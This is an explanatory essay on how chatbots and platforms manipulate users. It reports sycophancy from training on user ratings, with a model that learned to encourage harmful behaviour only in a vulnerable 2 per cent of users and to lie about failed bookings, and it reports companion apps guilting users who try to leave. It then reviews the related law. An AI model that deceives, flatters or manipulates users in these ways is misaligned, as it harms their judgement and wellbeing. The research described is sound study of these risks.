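Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 visitors to a shop's website buy a $50 product, and that a chatbot raises this to 116. If the product is worth $70 to each of the 16 extra buyers, they gain $320 in total. If it is worth only $20 to each, they lose $480. The shop takes in an extra $800 either way. Returns and ratings only partly separate the two cases, because people often keep things they never use, and some, like the kitchen-machine buyer, cannot return what they bought.

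Competition may limit AI's influence more in politics than in shops. If both sides in an election use equally good chatbots, their efforts may partly cancel out. Rival shops with equally good chatbots would compete over which kitchen machine a customer buys, but none of them would profit from persuading her to buy nothing. She could ask her own AI for advice, which would help if nobody was paying for it to recommend kitchen machines.

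Shops are better placed than university researchers to measure the harm, because they already sell real products to people who spend their own money. A shop could have its chatbot promote a product to a random half of its customers and only answer questions from the other half. Three months later, it could ask the buyers in both groups whether they still used the product and would pay the same price again. If the promotion had mostly added buyers who had stopped using the product or would not pay that price again, the extra sales would be evidence of harm, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

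## How training for approval and engagement makes AI manipulative or habit-forming

The chatbots that pushed sponsored e-books were following researchers' instructions, but a chatbot can also become manipulative without being told to. If its developer trains it to earn high ratings, clicks or return visits, and some users reward flattery or come back because they have grown dependent, the training reinforces the flattery and the behavior that keeps dependent users returning.

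### How ratings change a chatbot

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like those that scored well. The scores often come from paid raters, but a company can also use its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are free and show what customers like.

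Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot that they want to leave their job and gamble for a living. If it praises their courage, 60 of them click thumbs-up, compared with only 50 if it asks how they will pay the rent. Training on these clicks makes praise more common, even if nobody at the company wants that. The scoring system records the clicks the same evening, but it never records any savings people lose months later.

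The result is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for AI that serves users' well-being, argues that sycophancy is predictable when ratings reward affirmation, because the model comes to treat comforting someone and endorsing her beliefs as the same thing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a tilt in people's ratings carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

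Even if 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice and disapprove of encouragement to do something harmful, their preference does not protect the other two, who react the opposite way.

| How the chatbot behaves | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 98 | 2 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 98 |
| Honest with the 98, encouraging with the two | 100 | 0 |

A chatbot scores highest by being honest if it can't tell its users apart, but if it can, it scores highest by encouraging only the two people whom encouragement will harm.

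### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce this strategy. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. In another, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking failed with an error they could not see.

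At first the model behaved acceptably in nearly every setting, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then changed the temptation setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Those users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held in a further check without that hint.

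Two remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but barely reduced the harmful advice. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

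Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original. They showed none at all for the model that targeted 2 per cent of users. The models' written reasoning was a better warning sign. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but it often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive them.

Williams and colleagues decided which replies their simulated users would reward, so the experiments show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people give them. The models were small, even for 2024, although larger ones from Google developed the same behaviour.

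### The update OpenAI withdrew

Five months later, a similar failure reached real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

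The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to OpenAI's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

The new version did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

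In its own early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Still, the episode shows that user ratings and trial results can favour a model its own developer considers harmful.

Whether OpenAI manipulated users through this flattery depends on the account of manipulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI therefore did not intend the flattery, and on Noggle's 1996 account it manipulated nobody. On Klenk's account, carelessness about how an influence works can be enough for manipulation. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI did care, but a developer that now trains on users' clicks without checking for flattery can no longer call the result unforeseeable.

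### What flattery does to judgement

A flattering chatbot may tell a user that she treated a friend well when she didn't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

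In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imaginary conflict. They were about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI.

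These experiments didn't include people who had talked to neither chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the less flattering chatbot encouraging people to apologise. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised, and some who felt more in the right may have been correct. But in the imaginary conflicts, readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so by that standard flattery made people's judgement worse.

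Part of the harm falls on the friend who never gets an apology. She did not agree to the conversation, so the user's consent cannot justify her loss.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on participants' answers would make the problem worse.

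People may also not notice how flattery harms them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave beginners chatbots with high or low sycophancy to help them solve problems, and the beginners were largely unaware of the sycophancy's effect. One participant who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the quality of their own questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

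### When a user says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from adverts, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their makers have reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had an AI model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app.

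In five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

The researchers then tried five of these tactics on 1,161 adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

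| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in an imagined scene | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

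The hint kept people chatting without making the conversation more enjoyable. When the researchers repeated the hint test with another 1,160 people, those who had chatted for 15 minutes rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100 after the hint, compared with 52 after a neutral reply. Their enjoyment was about 57 either way. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

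An extra minute and a half does a user very little harm, though the harm grows if it happens every night. The tactic is hard to defend as giving her what she wants, because she has just said she wants to go. In that respect it resembles the betting company's free bet. De Freitas and colleagues had no access to the companies' internal workings, so their audit does not show whether staff wrote these tactics or training produced them. But the results from Flourish show that a companion app can operate without them.

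### Wanting more while enjoying it less

A longer conversation is weak evidence of a habit, which takes weeks to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, therefore followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot with a steering vector, a numerical adjustment to a model's internal workings that strengthens or weakens a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and tried to build a relationship.

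In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would have chosen a warm version and overestimated how engaging people would find it a month later.

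Participants grew more attached to the chatbot over the month, even as they felt less understood by it. Each week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and this sadness increased faster with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also keener to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together. Someone who tires of a television series stops watching it, so continued watching is some evidence that viewers benefit. In addiction, wanting can persist or grow while liking fades. In Bernheim and Rangel's account of drugs, the impulse to use likewise grows out of proportion to the pleasure. If this happens with a chatbot, a user's return visits no longer show that it is good for her, and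 a company that trains it to increase return visits will strengthen the wanting whether or not she still likes using it.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. That figure means little on its own, because a quarter of people would show the same pattern if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance. Comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm versions also discussed personal matters instead of politics, one more did for every 11.

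However, the changes were small. Enjoyment of the warm versions fell by about 3 points over the month, while sadness rose by about 6 points across all versions. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people may be sad to lose something they enjoyed without being addicted to it.

Kirk and colleagues also point out differences from drug addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually creates more dependence, but people became most attached to the moderately warm version and were put off by the warmest. The warm versions also didn't measurably damage people's emotional health or social lives over four weeks. They had no measurable benefit either, so the researchers think the main risk for most people is that chatting displaces something better.

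Chatbots may nevertheless be moving towards the level of warmth that creates the most attachment. The researchers scored 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored roughly halfway between the experiment's unadjusted chatbot and its moderately warm one.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

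*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

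People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers did not choose how long each person talked. Someone whose relationship ended halfway through the trial might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

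The conditions that the researchers assigned had less alarming results. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topic.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialized less. The trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum that the researchers had asked for. The researchers also paid each person $100 to complete the study, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).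 The results may therefore be weak evidence about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours.

A later experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so they may have become less lonely because they had to ask other people for help. As in the Facebook experiments, participants' expectations may have affected their answers.

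Other experiments found that AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. But in another experiment, texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

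These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who would otherwise watch YouTube alone that evening may feel better after talking to a companion chatbot, while someone who would have called a friend may end up lonelier. The relief may also fade. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. The participants came from the general population, so the result does not rule out a lasting benefit for very lonely people.

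### Why a developer might hold back

A company can lose money by making its users dependent. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the neediest and most controlling replies were more likely to say they would leave the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. Replies that hinted at one more thing to say kept people talking longest but did not raise these risks for the company. Fear of losing customers may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one.

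How a company charges also affects whether it gains from longer conversations. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 20 cents in computing. The company keeps $18 if she talks for 10 hours but only $8 if she talks for 60, so it would prefer her to stay subscribed and talk less. If it instead earns 30 cents an hour from adverts, it gains 10 cents from every extra hour and would prefer her to talk more. A subscription still gives the company a reason to make her attached, since she will keep paying if she can't bear to leave.

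OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that a company may also give up an apparently popular product to protect its users or its reputation. The update's sycophancy was conspicuous, and users complained within days. A chatbot that slowly became a little more agreeable might never provoke the same reaction.

### Rules against reliance and how to test them

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well. In late 2025, Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over harm to young people, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, according to *CompanionBench* (2026).

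A rule against dependence is harder to write than an age limit, because heavy use may be harmless and someone may depend on a chatbot she uses for only a few minutes a day. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) suggests looking at the form that reliance takes, and defines emotional reliance as excessive when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. A developer could look for these signs in conversations, such as a user saying she has cancelled plans with friends to keep talking.

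Outsiders can check some of this without a company's help. *INTIMA* (2025) tests how chatbots respond to users who seek companionship. It separates replies that deepen the user's attachment, including attempts to prolong the conversation beyond what the question needs, from replies that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting support from other people. *CompanionBench* tests whether a chatbot gives real support, which includes challenging the user when appropriate, or only sounds warm. It reports that leading models mostly fail to give real support.

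Such tests measure how a chatbot behaves, not whether it complies with its developer's rules. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, whose developer had a written rule against sycophancy, but they compared the models with human advisers rather than with that rule. To check compliance, an auditor would need to turn each company's rules into specific test cases and rerun them after every update, since the GPT-4o update changed the chatbot's behaviour within two days.

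Testing single replies can catch a chatbot that begs a user not to leave, but it would miss the gap between how much users want to use a chatbot and how much they like it, which emerged only over repeated conversations. To detect that gap, a developer would have to randomly assign users a warmer or cooler version for at least a month, and regularly ask them whether they still enjoy it and whether they would rather use it less.

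## Where the law turns harmful selling into a legal wrong

To make the kitchen-machine seller refund $300, the buyer or a regulator has to show a court that he broke a particular legal rule. Showing that the sale left her worse off is not enough. Some rules require proof of a lie or a serious loss, while others require only proof that the seller distorted her decision. Because countries have different rules, the same sale can be lawful in one and unlawful in another.

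### Claims the buyer could bring herself

To prove fraud, a buyer generally has to show that the seller knowingly made a false statement about something important, that he meant her to rely on it, and that she reasonably did so and lost money. The kitchen-machine seller described the machine accurately, so a fraud claim fails. He didn't say why he had chosen that evening, but a seller dealing with a stranger usually has no duty to explain his marketing.

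Undue influence comes closer, because it can cover pressure on a weakened person even when nobody lies. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher had gone about 40 hours without sleep after an arrest when two school officials came to his flat and urged him to resign at once. He did, and a California appeals court later let his suit to undo the resignation proceed. The court listed signs of excessive pressure, such as an unusual time or place, several persuaders against one person, and a demand for an immediate decision. The kitchen-machine buyer was also tired, but nobody pressed her, and she could have closed the page.

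Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. Courts usually look for both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour the seller. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. A New York court ruled that they had already paid enough. But courts compare the price with the market price, and the buyer of the kitchen machine complains that it was worth nothing to her. If other shops also charge about $300 for it, the price is not unfair in this sense.

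### Unfair commercial practices

Few buyers would go to court over $300, but a regulator can act for all of a seller's customers at once. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a practice as unfair if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into law in 1994:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
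- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The injury is substantial if the seller uses his method widely, because the FTC counts small losses to many people as substantial injury. The benefits are harder to find, since customers who really want a kitchen machine would buy one just as happily at noon. Targeting them on evenings when they feel low mainly helps the seller.

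The FTC would have more trouble showing that the buyer could not reasonably have avoided her loss, since she could have waited until morning. But its 1980 policy statement on unfairness covers sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making, as well as those who create one. The buyer also did not know that the seller had picked her worst moment. The FTC would therefore have an arguable but uncertain case.

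The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) can be breached without injuring anyone. It bans a list of practices outright, including false claims that an offer is about to end, so the mattress shop's clock is unlawful even if no customer loses money. The timed advert is not on the list, but the directive also bans aggressive selling, which includes knowingly exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A bereavement could qualify, but feeling low for an evening probably would not.

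The directive's general ban is more promising for the buyer. A practice breaches the ban if it falls short of the care and honesty people can reasonably expect from a trader and is likely to distort their decisions materially. Courts normally consider the effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably observant and careful. When a trader targets a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. If a court accepted tired and unhappy customers as such a group, the seller could not defend the advert by saying that a cheerful customer would have ignored it.

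### Article 5 of the AI Act

Suppose the seller used an AI system to choose the evening. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) has several elements, and a regulator must prove all of them.

| Element | The AI-timed sale |
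|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | arguable, since she saw the advert but not the reason for its timing |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | arguable, since she had the facts but judged them badly |
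| The person makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | yes, she would have refused at noon |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | probably not, at $300 |

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It might protect a buyer with severe depression or heavy debts, but ordinary tiredness doesn't fit any of these categories. This ban also requires significant harm.

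The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the harm requirement in the 2021 draft, because harm can build up without any single event being serious. For example, in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion app's hint that it had one more thing to say kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If that happened every night, a user would lose about eight hours a year. No single evening would cause significant harm, and a regulator might not think eight hours did either, even though a million such users would lose eight million hours in total.

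The final Act partly addresses this criticism. Its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, and Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a group as well as to one person. It is unclear whether many small losses to unconnected people count as significant harm to a group. Article 5(1)(b) does not mention harm to a group, so a system that takes a little from each of many vulnerable people is more likely to fall outside it.

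Changing one fact can change the result under several tests. The table gives the likely outcomes for the timed offer, the same offer with a false deadline, and an offer to a widow by a seller who knows she is bereaved. In each case, an AI system chose when to make the offer.

| Test | Accurate $300 offer on a low evening | The same offer with a false deadline | Accurate $20,000 offer in the week after her husband's death |
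|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | no | probably, if the deadline cost her money | no |
| Undue influence | no | unlikely | only if he also pressed her |
| Unconscionability | unlikely | unlikely | possible, if the terms were very one-sided |
| US unfairness test | arguable | probably, and also deceptive | probably |
| EU unfair practices | arguable | yes | probably |
| AI Act, Article 5 | probably not | probably not | possible |

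### Amazon's Prime subscriptions

A regulator can avoid most of these arguments when a specific rule applies. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, an American seller of automatically renewing subscriptions must clearly disclose the terms before taking payment details, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. To prove a violation, the FTC doesn't have to show that the seller manipulated anyone.

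In 2023, the FTC sued Amazon under this statute and the FTC Act, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

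The statute does not protect someone who knowingly subscribes and then forgets. In 2023 the FTC proposed a broader rule that would have required sellers of many kinds of subscriptions to send annual reminders, but the final 2024 version dropped this requirement. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025 because of a procedural error by the FTC. The inattentive subscribers whom Einav and colleagues studied may therefore lose as much as some of Amazon's unwilling subscribers without a claim under federal law.

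### The case of K.G.M.

A negligence claim requires carelessness, but not deception or defective consent. A company owes the users of its product reasonable care and is liable if its lack of care is a substantial cause of an injury. A driver who agrees to drive a car can still sue a manufacturer that fitted it with bad brakes.

K.G.M., a Californian woman who was 20 at the time of the trial, brought this kind of claim against Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. She said the companies had hooked her as a child and caused her anxiety, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Her lawyers argued that features of Meta's and YouTube's products, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations, encouraged compulsive use, and that the two companies knew of the danger but did not warn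 users.

In their defense, the companies cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* explains that she distinguished features related to publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as the timing of notifications, which it might not. The jury could therefore decide whether design had harmed K.G.M. independently of what she watched.

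In *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, Duffy describes the main disputes over the evidence. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficult childhood for her problems. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, answered that such difficulties gave the companies more reason to protect children. YouTube said its records showed she used the site only briefly each day, but Lanier replied that she had often watched without logging in. Meta's own documents showed that it had allowed filters that alter a user's appearance, despite warnings from employees and 18 experts that the filters could be harmful.

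On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the risks. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The jury held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent, so Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to K.G.M. The jury did not have to find that social media had caused all of K.G.M.'s problems, because a difficult childhood and an addictive app can both be substantial causes. It also did not find that Instagram harms most of its users, so the verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the Facebook experiments.

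On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Sunil's (2026) *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, she said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared".

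Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her conclusion that the evidence showed "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety" of young Instagram users. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July.

If the verdict survives, K.G.M. was legally wronged as well as harmed, because the companies breached a duty they owed to her in particular. They designed these features years before any jury had found such a breach. Courts can therefore recognise a wrong long after the harm, and in the meantime companies are unsure what they may do and can keep profiting.

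### Later trials and settlements

The next cases in Los Angeles settled without a second verdict. K.D.B. and S.J., aged 18 and 16, said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and other platforms at about nine. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. shortly before their trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both on 2 November.

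Morris, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 injury cases are pending. Settlements compensate the people who sue but don't set binding precedent, so these cases still depend heavily on the outcome of the K.G.M. appeal.

American states have mostly relied on consumer-protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury found Meta liable in March for unconscionable trade practices in its claims about safety. The jury imposed a $375 million penalty. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that New Mexico won a judgment of nearly $1 billion in a related case in August. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

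A larger coalition of states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children, and of lying about the risks. Meta tried to stop the trial by appealing under Section 230. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that a federal appeals court said it had no power to hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. A deception claim must also rest on particular statements. The trial court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* noted that neither side had identified those statements, and told the states to do so before trial.

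Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial, for up to $17 billion over ten years. It continued to deny the allegations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes it must make for users under 18, including:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift;
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
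- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default;
- no counts of likes or reactions;
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised.

Whether a limit is on by default may matter more than whether a company offers it. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that only 1.8 per cent of teenagers had used "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that Meta promoted as a safety measure. By contrast, most people in the 2020 phone experiment used time limits when researchers helped to set them up. A company can offer a limit that would help people and lose little screen time if few of them turn it on.

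Some terms become stricter if rivals accept similar ones, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the night-time block running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This makes sense if teenagers would otherwise move to TikTok, because Meta would then lose users without teenagers getting more sleep. About 30 per cent of the payment also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar restrictions and making payments of their own.

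The money alone may not change much. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta made a net profit of around $16 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, a payment of $1.7 billion a year is about ten days' profit.

Courts have also rejected some claims. A California appeals court ruled in November that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). New York's highest court freed technology companies from claims over a racist gunman's murder of ten people in Buffalo (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta, Google Beat Liability Claims Over NY Mass Shooting*). Both claims linked the companies to the harm less directly than K.G.M.'s did, since she said that her own use had injured her.

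European regulators can act against addictive design without waiting for an injured user to sue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' mental health. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act. A preliminary finding carries no fine and the company can respond to it, but a final one can lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

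### Chatbot lawsuits and companion laws

Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer less clearly than it protects a social network, because the chatbot's replies are not posts by other users. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Her claims included defective design and inadequate warnings. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

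The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence and discussed methods of suicide with him, and that OpenAI was negligent in its design and warnings. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court response that November, it said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Such cases are harder to divide into design and content than K.G.M.'s, because the developer's training produces the harmful replies.

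*What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, suggests separating claims about a dangerous mechanism from objections to what an AI system said. It accepts that a developer who markets a chatbot as a source of emotional support will struggle to deny responsibility for users' foreseeable reliance on it. But almost everything a chatbot does reflects a design decision. If a design decision were enough for liability, developers might make chatbots refuse to answer lawful and useful questions about sensitive subjects.

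Legislators have begun to impose narrower duties. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar protocol and, for users the operator knows are minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets an injured user sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

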